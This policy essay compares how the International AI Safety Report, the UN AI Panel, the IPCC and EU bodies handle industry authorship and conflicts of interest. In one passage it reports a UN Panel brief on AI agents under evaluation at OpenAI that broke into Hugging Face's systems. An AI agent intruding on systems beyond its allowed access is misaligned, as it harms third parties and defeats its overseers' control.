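# Should industry-affiliated researchers author intergovernmental scientific assessments of AI risk?

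## Who writes the international assessments of AI risk, and what part does industry play?

An intergovernmental scientific assessment is a report that many governments commission or mandate, in which experts synthesise existing research without prescribing policy. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988. AI now has two such assessments. The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and grew out of the AI safety summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The second assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel published its first report in July 2026.

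Both groups of authors select evidence from other people's published work, word the findings and state how much confidence those findings deserve, but they run no experiments of their own. The UN Panel's first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), for example, cited one study in which the length of "certain software tasks" that leading systems can accomplish doubled every four to seven months. It added that, if the rate continues, AI agents will soon complete work that takes human programmers days or weeks. Choosing that study, including the word "certain" and putting the extrapolation in the executive summary were all judgments.

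People and companies can take part in an assessment in several ways. An author drafts and decides the text. An adviser gives guidance on it, and a reviewer comments on drafts, but neither has a vote on the outcome. A funder pays for the work. Authors can also cite a company's papers or test results as evidence without anyone from the company being involved. Companies that build AI models or systems (AI developers, or labs) have reviewed one of the two assessments, and some of their employees are authors on the other.

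Employment is the most visible tie to industry, but a researcher may also consult for a company with a stake in the assessment, own its shares or receive research funding from it. A list of job titles will not show these other ties.

### The International AI Safety Report

Thirty nations agreed at the Bletchley summit to build a shared evidence base on the most advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, a role it shared for the 2026 edition with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

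The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets out the rules. The Chair makes the final decision on the report's scope, writing group and content, including its wording, and appoints the senior advisers. Governments contribute through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one person. The panel comments on drafts, and the Chair and secretariat seek consensus among its members. If they find none, the Chair decides, and a nominee who still disagrees can ask for a footnote or an appendix entry.

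So governments choose advisers but do not approve the text. In the IPCC they do approve the summaries for policymakers, as Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points out. (Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.)

This arrangement relies heavily on one person's judgement. For the 2026 edition, Bengio narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. This excluded bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. Bengio attributed the change to extensive consultation and a wish to complement other efforts, including the UN Panel. Such a decision may matter more to an AI developer than the wording of any single finding.

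Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the contributors to the second edition by role and give affiliations for most of them. The table counts those from AI developers and other businesses. Its count for the Expert Advisory Panel uses the July 2025 membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page.

| Role in the 2026 edition | Number | From AI developers or other businesses |
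|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 0 |
| Lead writers, chapter leads and core writers | 9 | 0 |
| Writing group | 24 | 0 |
| Advisers to the Chair | 2 | 0 |
| Senior advisers | 24 | 0 |
| Expert Advisory Panel (July 2025) | 31 named | 2 |
| Industry reviewers | 18 firms | 18 |

The writing group includes people from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. A broader definition of industry might include one or both, which would change the zeros. But no writer is listed under a company that builds frontier models.

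Governments nominated the two business people on the Expert Advisory Panel. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony Group, and Mexico nominated José Ramón López Portillo, managing director of LobsterTel. By the time the second edition appeared, there were 29 nominating nations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had a Commerce Department lawyer on the July 2025 list but is not among those 29.

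Industry takes part as a reviewer. Five of the 18 firms listed are the best-known American developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others are Advai, Cohere, Deloitte, Digital Umuganda, Domyn, G42, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, HumAIn, IBM, LG AI Research, Naver and Qhala. The list includes no Chinese developer. The headings don't fully separate industry from civil society, since NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software companies, is listed under civil society. A further group of "informal reviewers" is listed without affiliations. It includes James Manyika and Allan Dafoe, who have held senior posts at Google and Google DeepMind respectively.

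Outside subject experts comment on early drafts before reviewers see a consolidated one. The writers then consider the feedback and, in the words of Bengio and colleagues, "incorporate it where appropriate".

That procedure helps explain a statement on the publication page of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025): "There was no industry or government influence over the content." On the same page, the government thanks industry leaders for "valuable input" and says that the Chair and writers included feedback where needed. Both statements can be true only if "influence" means the power to decide the content. Companies did not have that power, but they, like civil society groups, had a chance to persuade those who did.

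The record is weaker on disclosure. The 2024 principles call for transparency about sources and about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". They also call for their own review and update before any further report, but the 2024 text is still on the UK government's page, where the latest logged change, on 4 July 2025, was to the list of advisory panel members. The rules on the Chair's authority expressly apply only to the first two versions, from May 2024 and January 2025, so the second edition followed them by custom. The principle on interests has no such limit. Bengio and colleagues met it by giving names and affiliations, but the second edition has no section where individual writers declare shareholdings, grants or consulting work.

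### The rules of the UN Panel

The UN Panel started from a written duty to disclose. It is in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. Three of its paragraphs bear on industry:

- Paragraph 2 requires "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" from every candidate, whether the interest at stake is one of money, career or private life. Candidates must make the disclosure with the nomination and, after appointment, "on an ongoing basis".
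- Paragraph 3 excludes employees of the UN system and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.
- Paragraph 11 encourages states, foundations and the private sector to support the Panel through voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency".

The Assembly thus excluded the UN's own staff but left company staff eligible, and a single AI developer could hold two seats. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* repeated these terms and added that the position is unpaid, so a member who works for a company is presumably still paid by that company. Paragraphs 2 and 11 together require donations to be public but not members' disclosures, and critics have since complained that the Panel publishes no disclosures.

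The duty to disclose nearly ended up weaker. Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations, released a zero draft on 19 March 2025. It put a 20-member Expert Committee in charge of a 40-member Advisory Committee, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks. Under the draft, candidates for both committees "shall provide full disclosure" of interests that might affect their impartiality. In its comments on the draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed this clause and argued for private-sector members.

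By the second revision of the UN text, the two committees had become one panel of 40, and the wording on disclosure had softened so that it only "encourages" candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. In other respects, this version went further than the zero draft, extending disclosure to members already in office and covering "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest".

The third revision followed on 24 June (Digital Watch, *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*). In it, the UN negotiators changed "encourages" to "requires", banned UN employees, capped members at two per nationality, made donations public and deleted the words "actual, potential and perceived". The fourth revision, of 17 July, replaced the nationality cap with a cap on affiliation (UN, 2025). The resolution adopted on 26 August includes both caps.

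Candidates must now disclose all conflicts of interest, but the Assembly no longer specifies that perceived conflicts count, and candidates make the first judgement about what qualifies. Oweke recalls that negotiators argued hard over how independent the Panel should be from governments, whereas the need to protect it from big tech "garnered widespread agreement". Even so, the negotiators wrote no rule against company employees serving on it.

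### Who sits on the UN Panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, by the count in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly, which made the appointments. Short biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* show five with current posts at large companies:

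- Joëlle Barral (France) leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Ethiopia) leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Maximilian Nickel (Germany) is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese (Italy) is chief scientist of the software company Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.
- Andrei Neznamov (Russia) is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank, which also develops AI.

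Oweke counts four of the forty Panel members as having primary positions at big US tech firms, which matches this list if Neznamov is excluded. Oweke therefore doubts whether the Panel can avoid industry influence, and notes that some of the firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

Founders of smaller firms make up another group. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a quantum and AI company, and is its chief scientific officer. Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS, and Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of the AI services firm Ghamut. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI and Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, though both now work mainly at research institutions. A founder's stake may well matter more to them than a salary does to a Microsoft employee, but the Panel is much less likely to judge CoastGIS than Microsoft.

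Two members have left senior posts in business or finance. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and has directed Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, since 2023. Leslie Teo was chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. He now leads work on the open-source language model of AI Singapore, a national programme, which shows that an AI developer need not be a company.

Most of the remaining members are academics, and some work on both assessments. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, members of the UN Panel, were senior advisers to the report's 2026 edition. Balaraman Ravindran, another member, was India's nominee to its Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025.

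The five company employees are authors, a role that nobody from their firms has in Bengio's report. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its members had full discretion over the July 2026 report, which represents "a broad consensus" among them, though no member need endorse every point. Three staff of the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting and answered to the Panel on substance. A company employee is one of forty members and cannot dictate a finding, but consensus gives each member some power, which a reviewer lacks, to hold out for softer wording.

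In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced a brief on how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and raised serious questions about how companies train agents. No UN body reviews or approves such findings. No member of the Panel works for OpenAI, but some work for its competitors, and one works for Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor. Employees of a competitor may be tempted to judge OpenAI too harshly, and an employee of an investor may be tempted to judge it too leniently.

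### Objections at the appointment

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The UN summary of the meeting contains little about companies. The United States objected to having a UN panel at all, whoever its members were, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warning against attempts to regulate or stifle new technologies.

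Ukraine abstained, and its representative was the only speaker in the summary to allege a conflict of interest. He expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Although the bank role is a company post, Ukraine was worried about the state that owns the bank. No speaker in the summary objected to the employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or Salesforce.

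The British representative supported the Panel and urged its new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. The resolution addresses none of this. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text out of political expediency, so the Panel has had to devise its own procedures from scratch.

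### Who pays for the UN Panel

Paragraph 11 would allow an AI developer to give money, but the July 2026 report lists none among the donors. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the Panel published no amounts or conditions and did not separate money from in-kind support. They add that this "is not evidence of capture".

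Four days after the brief on OpenAI, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Because these ties run through philanthropy and investment, neither a ban on company employees nor the cap of two members per affiliation would remove them.

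## How do the IPCC's conflict-of-interest rules work, and how do the AI bodies compare?

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for more than twenty years. That changed after errors were found in its 2007 assessment and critics objected that its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, advised green energy companies and sat on their boards. Pachauri replied that he had given away everything the companies paid him. In March 2010, according to the IPCC's chronology, he and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures.

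In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council recommended that the IPCC adopt a "rigorous conflict-of-interest policy" for its senior leaders and everyone responsible for the content of its reports. A number of people had told the council's reviewers they were worried that the IPCC had no disclosure policy for its leaders and lead authors, according to a passage of the review that Curry (2011), a climate scientist, reproduced on her blog.

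A task group then studied how other scientific bodies handled conflicts of interest, and explained its choices in a background paper before the IPCC's May 2011 session (IPCC, 2011). It borrowed most from the US National Academy of Sciences. Some governments found its first draft too lax and others too elaborate. The group also worried that heavy paperwork would drive away the IPCC's volunteer scientists. Governments approved a policy that May and the procedures for applying it in November.

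### What counts as a conflict

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2011), last amended in 2024, requires disclosure from elected leaders, coordinating lead authors, lead authors, review editors (who check how authors deal with comments) and professional support staff. It does not require disclosure from outside expert reviewers or from contributing authors, who supply material for a chapter. The task group left out contributing authors because they have no decisive role in drafting.

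If the IPCC's conflict-of-interest rules applied to the same roles in the AI bodies, the International AI Safety Report's Chair and writers would have to fill in disclosure forms, as would every member of the UN Panel. The report's industry reviewers would not have to.

Paragraph 11 defines a conflict of interest as any current professional, financial or other interest that could "significantly impair the individual's objectivity" or "create an unfair advantage for any person or organization". Authors must also disclose potential conflicts, meaning circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity. The US academy's definition, which the IPCC otherwise followed closely, does not explicitly cover the appearance of a conflict. Paragraph 13 rules out assessing a person's character or ability to be objective despite the interest, so an evaluator who finds a conflict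 is not accusing anyone of dishonesty.

Paragraph 12 distinguishes conflict of interest from bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. Someone who holds such a view but does not stand to gain from it has no conflict. A computer scientist who has argued for years that advanced AI threatens humanity is biased in this sense, and so is one who has spent years dismissing the threat. The IPCC would not exclude either of them and would try to put both on the author team. The task group also wanted business people on author teams, and relied on balance to make that possible. The US academy is stricter about bias, because it can turn away a person so committed to one view that they will not consider contrary evidence.

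Paragraph 12 also contains a narrower test than paragraph 11, under which a conflict exists where someone "could secure a direct and material gain through outcomes in an IPCC product". An oil company's economist on a fixed salary might well have impaired objectivity but gain nothing directly from a chapter. The guidance attached to the disclosure form joins the two tests with an "and", which favours the narrower reading. This is a weakness in the drafting, and much of the later argument about oil company employees depends on it.

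The policy covers only current interests. It excludes a job that ended last year, if that job can no longer reasonably affect behaviour, and a job that someone might seek next year.

### Who reads the forms

Authors complete a disclosure form before they start work and report any changes every year. The form covers employment and consulting, research support, investments, intellectual property, expert testimony, outside posts and sources of travel funding. Research support includes equipment and facilities as well as cash. Investments include stock options, but authors may leave out broadly diversified funds.

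Authors judge which of their interests are significant and relevant. The task group accepted that this would catch less than a rule requiring people to list all their assets, but it thought such a rule would be invasive and burdensome for both authors and evaluators.

The Bureau of the relevant working group, a committee of elected scientists, evaluates its authors' forms. It can refer difficult cases to the IPCC's Conflict of Interest Committee, and authors who disagree with the Bureau can ask that committee for a review. The task group had wanted five outside specialists on the committee to make it more independent, but governments filled it with the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two legal experts from its parent organisations. Under the working methods of the IPCC (2012), committee members withdraw from cases about themselves, their close associates or a decision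 of their own Bureau.

An author can resolve a conflict by selling or giving up the interest, or by recusing themselves from the discussions and decisions it affects. Someone whose conflict cannot be resolved this way may not take part. In exceptional circumstances, however, the committee may keep an author who makes a "unique contribution" if it can manage the conflict without harming the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for tolerating it.

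Everything else is confidential. The secretariat archives the forms for five years after the assessment cycle ends, then destroys them. Outsiders can't find out what an author declared, or whether anyone asked that author to leave the room. The committee's report to the IPCC's March 2026 session was less than a page long (IPCC, 2026). Its members had reviewed 46 forms from the IPCC's elected leaders, along with the annual reports of the working groups' Bureaux. They identified no conflict of interest, but had not reviewed the authors' forms individually.

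Under the IPCC's rules, therefore, authors declare their interests in confidence, and colleagues decide what to do about them. The rules are not a precedent for public declarations or for a ban on company employees.

### Authors from Greenpeace and Saudi Aramco

The first large dispute broke out when the policy was only weeks old. In May 2011 the IPCC promoted its special report on renewable energy with a press release that led with the claim that renewables might supply close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050. The report reviewed 164 scenarios and examined four in depth, and the figure came from the most optimistic of the four. Greenpeace had commissioned that scenario. One of its employees, Sven Teske, had helped to develop it and was a lead author of the chapter that assessed it.

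The IPCC critic Stephen McIntyre traced the connection in a Climate Audit blog post, *IPCC WG3 and the Greenpeace Karaoke* (2011). Others soon complained that the IPCC had let an author review his own work and let Greenpeace dictate the headline, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011).

Ottmar Edenhofer, co-chair of the working group responsible, replied in *Nature Climate Change* with *Different views ensure IPCC balance*. He wrote that the German Aerospace Center had carried out the study, a peer-reviewed journal had published it, and the chapter team, not Teske alone, had chosen it for closer analysis. He added that leading experts always assess some of their own work, and that the US academy does not generally treat this as a conflict when that work is part of a wider body of material. He also argued that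 the IPCC has a duty to include experts from industry and campaign groups.

His defence is stronger for the 164 scenarios than for the four. One study among 164 is clearly part of a wider body of work, but one in four is a large share, especially when it supplies the headline. Edenhofer attributed the misunderstanding to the press release.

Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, accused the critics of a double standard. The same report had three contributors from Chevron, and the critics had not complained about Raymond Wright of the Petroleum Corporation of Jamaica, who worked on Teske's own chapter. Under the current rules, Teske would have to disclose his job, but it is hard to see what direct and material gain the chapter could have brought him, so his case looks more like bias than a conflict of interest. However, interim guidance from a different working group, in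 force at the time, treated a lead author's seat on an advocacy group's board as a conflict.

The longer dispute has been over oil company employees. In April 2017, civil society groups wrote to the IPCC about the selection of senior ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco employees to help write its special report on 1.5°C of warming. Global Policy Forum's *ExxonMobil and SaudiAramco to write intergovernmental report on impacts of global warming* (2017) reproduces the letter. According to Geoengineering Monitor, the letter had 108 signatories, who considered the selection a breach of the IPCC's policy. Truthout reported that, for the next full assessment, a senior Saudi Aramco employee was one of two coordinating lead authors of a chapter and a longtime Chevron employee was a review editor.

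The IPCC still appoints authors from industry. In 2025 it named Mustafa Babiker, an economist who has worked for Saudi Aramco for almost two decades, as a coordinating lead author of its seventh assessment (Mathiesen, 2025, *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*). *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body* (Mathiesen, 2025) reports that critics called his nomination "political capture", while a Saudi spokesperson said the country works to ensure that IPCC reports "reflect rigorous science".

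In September 2026 the *Guardian* examined the biographies of 223 lead authors in the working group on cutting emissions. It found 20 cases of concern, more than half with Saudi links, according to a summary in Rzeczpospolita's *Pracownicy giganta naftowego piszą kluczowy raport klimatyczny* (2026). Babiker's tie to Saudi Aramco was not secret. He had told a fellow author that he had declared it on his form, and an earlier IPCC list of reviewers gives the company as his affiliation.

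Other ties were less visible. Diego Moya Pinta has worked for Saudi Aramco since 2022, but the IPCC listed him only under Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post. Zain Yamani, a professor at a Saudi university, did joint research with an Aramco division while he was an IPCC author. His position is similar to that of an academic who works closely with an AI lab.

The IPCC replied that it had identified no conflicts, that professional affiliations are not in themselves a conflict, and that the situations could be resolved. This reply comes third-hand from Agracia (2026), *11 investigadores del IPCC, señalados por sus vínculos con Arabia Saudita*, a blog post that reposted a French article about the investigation. If the wording is accurate, officials may have asked some of these authors to recuse themselves or take other steps, but the process is confidential, so outsiders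 can't tell whether they did.

### Three candidates under the IPCC's text

Suppose an AI assessment adopted the IPCC policy word for word, changing only the subject, and had three hypothetical candidates for lead author of a chapter on how well AI developers' safeguards work.

Ana works for an AI lab and holds stock options in it. The form asks about both, so she discloses both. A harsh chapter could lower the value of her options, which gives her a conflict even on the narrow test. If she gave up the options, she would still depend on the lab for her salary, but the IPCC's reply about Saudi Aramco suggests evaluators might accept that. Recusal would be awkward, because a lead author who withdrew whenever the team discussed her employer or its competitors would have little left to write in this chapter. The evaluators could move her to another chapter. They could also ask the committee to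 declare her contribution unique, which would make her conflict public.

Ben is a professor whose research runs on computing credits from the same lab, though the author list would show only his university. The form doesn't mention credits, but they count as non-financial research support, so he should declare them. Whether they create a conflict depends on their terms. He has little to gain from writing a mild chapter if he already has the credits and can't lose them. But if the lab decides each spring whether to renew them, he could lose a good deal by writing a harsh one, and an evaluator might ask him to forgo renewal until the report is out.

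Clara left the lab two years ago and holds no shares, but she has applied to return. Her old job is a past interest that she would probably not have to declare. Her pending application is a current interest, and it is the example given in paragraph 14. The form has no question about job applications, so she would have to mention hers under the catch-all at the end. Withdrawing it would resolve the conflict. But if she only planned to apply after publication, the policy would not cover her, even though she would have much the same reason to please the lab. The World Health Organization (WHO) was stricter about past interests when the IPCC's task group studied its rules in 2011, and asked experts for four years of employment history.

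### How the other bodies differ

| Body | Can company employees draft? | Disclosure | Who acts on a conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Yes | Confidential form, later destroyed | Working group Bureau or Conflict of Interest Committee |
| UN Panel | Yes, with at most two members per affiliation | Mandatory for candidates and members; no individual declarations in the July 2026 report | Not explained in the July 2026 report |
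| International AI Safety Report | None from an AI developer did in 2026 | Public names and affiliations; no section for individual interests | The Chair has the final say on the writing group |
| EU scientific panel | No employees of AI providers, and no contractors whose independence the contract could affect | Declarations of interest, intended to be public | The EU's AI Office, which can dismiss an expert |
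| WHO's cancer agency | Not if they have a conflict, though they may attend | Declaration of interests | The agency's secretariat |

The EU has the strictest employment rule in the table. The scientific panel under its AI Act consists of independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (European Union, 2025) bars members from being employed by any AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Experts must declare any interest, their own or a close relative's, that someone might reasonably perceive as compromising. The accompanying recital, which explains the rule's purpose, adds that declarations should be public.

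Ana could not serve on that panel. Ben might also be ineligible if his credits come with a contract. Clara could serve but would have to declare her application. Article 10 does not mention shares, so an academic who owns a large stake in a lab would have to declare it but would not be automatically barred.

The EU may have more reason to be strict than a body that writes scientific assessments. Its panel supports enforcement and can warn the AI Office about risks from a particular company's model. An employee of that company would have a conflict of interest, as would an employee of a competitor, because they would be helping to decide whether regulators investigate the company. An assessment that synthesises published research does not affect a single firm so directly. But the difference is smaller when the UN Panel issues a brief on an incident at one company, as it did for OpenAI in September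 2026.

The WHO's cancer agency, which judges whether substances and exposures cause cancer, lets experts with a conflict of interest attend its meetings and share what they know, but not draft the assessment. Under such a rule Ana would be an adviser. According to the IPCC's task group, the WHO's general procedures in 2011 also allowed no more than half of the experts on a team to have a declared interest, and generally required the chair to have none. A team with five company employees out of forty would be well within that limit, but it might not be if experts with shares, grants or consulting fees were also counted.

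### The case against the UN Panel's disclosure

Besides the missing details about donors, Tucker and colleagues objected in July 2026 that the UN Panel's first report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They also faulted it for not explaining how the Panel manages those interests or how it decides on the report's content when members disagree.

Their comparison runs from the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable public database, through the WHO, which discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, to the IPCC's confidential forms. They want the UN Panel at the public end, because its own report warned about the concentration of power over AI in a few companies and countries. They make five proposals:

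- The Panel should publish its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching conclusions, including the threshold for consensus.
- It should publish meeting summaries, submissions of evidence and responses to expert feedback.
- It should present competing views where members disagree, and state how strong the evidence for each is.
- It should have comprehensive public declarations from every member, full details of its funding, and a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal.
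- Donors should pay into a common or protected fund, and a firewall should separate the Panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate.

Tucker and colleagues ask for public declarations of interest, which the IPCC has never required of climate scientists. A member of the UN Panel could fairly cite that precedent against publishing declarations, but not against the rest of the fourth proposal, because the IPCC has a written definition of a conflict, people assigned to evaluate each form, and a rule on what happens next. Resolution 79/325 requires Panel members to disclose their interests, but this gives the public little protection if the office receiving the disclosures has no stated procedure for acting on them.

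Some of the complaints concern bias more than conflicts of interest. Tucker and colleagues observe that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some prominent members, whose integrity they do not doubt. Declaring shareholdings would not correct this emphasis. The IPCC's remedy would be a better balance of authors. Tucker and colleagues also ask for attention to balance, and for the Panel to explain how it ranks its topics.

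Public declarations would at least let readers see ties like Ben's, though whether they make an assessment more accurate is an empirical question. They can be short. Tucker and colleagues' own article ends with a few lines in which Virginia Dignum discloses that she served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and the editors disclose that their publication has received money from the Omidyar Network.

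## Would the assessments be worse without industry authors?

The International Chamber of Commerce made the clearest case for industry authors in its comments on the UN Panel's zero draft. Many breakthroughs in AI come from the private sector, the ICC wrote, so the Panel should hear from the scientists behind them if its discussions are to be "reflective of real-world AI developments". It wanted the draft's promise of multidisciplinary membership to cover private-sector representatives. ICC (2025), commenting on an earlier UN paper, had also asked for a steering committee with one or two members from each sector. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, called it "essential" that the Panel include representatives from industry (CCIA, 2025).

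The ICC also welcomed the rule that members serve in a personal capacity. That rule is hard to reconcile with the ICC's request for representatives, since an employee serving in a personal capacity does not speak for the employer.

The full case for industry authorship depends on five premises:

1. Much of the expertise on frontier AI is inside companies.
2. Companies hold important facts about unreleased models, training and incidents that outsiders cannot get.
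3. Company employees would bring this knowledge with them if they were authors.
4. No lesser role, such as adviser or reviewer, would serve as well.
5. Without industry authors, a report would have less influence on the companies that need to act on it.

The ICC focuses on expertise. A critic can accept its point and still oppose industry authorship, because industry researchers can share what they know without deciding what the assessment says.

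### Where the expertise is

Companies build most of the leading models. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced 87 and academia one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Stanford HAI also reports that 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 31.59% into academia.

Academia, however, produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and industry 11.5%. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. The drop may only mean that companies now publish less of what they find. Still, an assessment that synthesises published research needs people who know that research well, and most of the researchers who write it work at universities.

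Building a model also takes different expertise from judging its effects. The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers biological weapons, manipulation, labour markets and human autonomy. An engineer who trains frontier models has no special authority on labour markets, but probably knows more than most academics about how developers run safety tests and how often safeguards fail in use. Expertise is therefore a strong reason to include industry authors in a few chapters, but a weak one in the rest.

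### What companies keep to themselves

The argument from access is stronger. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of several of their most resource-intensive models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on openness, reported an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

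For a risk assessment, a model's size usually matters less than what it can do and what has gone wrong with it, but outsiders often know little about those things either. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers should report the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of models they use inside their own companies, for example to do AI research or evaluate other models. It also finds that exactly what they should disclose remains unclear. Bengio and colleagues add that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well companies' safety practices work.

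Some company knowledge reaches the assessments without industry authors. Bengio and colleagues describe how Meta and Anthropic try to anticipate misuse of their models. They didn't need an author from either firm because both had published documents on it. But this only works for what a company chooses to publish.

### What an employee could say

An employee who knows an important fact may not be free to share it, because AI developers normally bind their staff to confidentiality. Serving in a personal capacity means that the employer should not instruct the member, but the duty of confidentiality still applies. A panel member from Google DeepMind who had seen unpublished test results would still need the company's permission to discuss them. A company willing to give permission could just as well send the results to the panel itself. Without permission, the member would have to keep quiet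 or risk dismissal and a lawsuit.

Whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover reports to a UN panel.

Colleagues might even take the member's silence as confirmation that a sentence about DeepMind was accurate, when the member knew it was wrong but could not say so.

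Restrictions on sources create another obstacle. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) drew on a July 2024 expert workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It noted that the forerunner of the International AI Safety Report relied solely on published sources and had no mechanism for using proprietary data. Under such a rule, industry authors could not cite their companies' unpublished data even if they were free to discuss it.

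The ICC wanted a similar limit at the UN. It asked for a clear statement that the Panel does no new research and only distils existing scientific knowledge. If "existing" means published, this request weakens the argument that industry authors would give the Panel access to what companies know.

Employees could still contribute judgement. Someone who has run safety tests at a lab may recognise a benchmark that developers no longer trust, or see that a published result depends on an odd test setup, and can explain either without revealing a secret. This helps most when a team is deciding which studies to rely on. That is a good reason to involve such people, though their judgement would add much less than inside information would.

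### Other ways to get the knowledge

Companies already contribute some of this judgement as reviewers, but they comment only after the writers have chosen most of the evidence. Advisers can contribute earlier. According to Pouget and colleagues, the senior advisers to the 2024 interim report included people from industry.

Hearings are another option. The EU's scientific panel, which bars employees of AI providers, can hold them under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). If three members ask for a hearing, the chair may have the secretariat organise one, and the Commission publishes who took part and what the hearing concluded. This puts companies on the record, whereas the International AI Safety Report names its reviewers but does not include their comments. A company can still decline to attend, or attend and say little.

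The EU panel also has a route that does not depend on goodwill. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, can ask for documents or information from the provider of a general-purpose model. The procedure has several steps:

- At least a third of the panel's members must authorise the request.
- The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information, and that the request goes no further than the task requires.
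- The AI Office weighs the request against the protection of trade secrets, and has two weeks to process it once it is complete.
- If the AI Office agrees, the Commission can demand the information from the provider.
- Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see the answer, for a limited time and under conditions of confidentiality.

Since August 2026, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) has also governed how providers must give the Commission access to the models themselves for evaluations.

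These powers can be used to obtain facts that an employee could not lawfully reveal. But they exist to enforce the AI Act, and the panel's published opinions must leave out trade secrets. Neither the UN Panel nor the International AI Safety Report has such powers, and neither could easily acquire them, because the powers depend on a regulator with authority over the companies.

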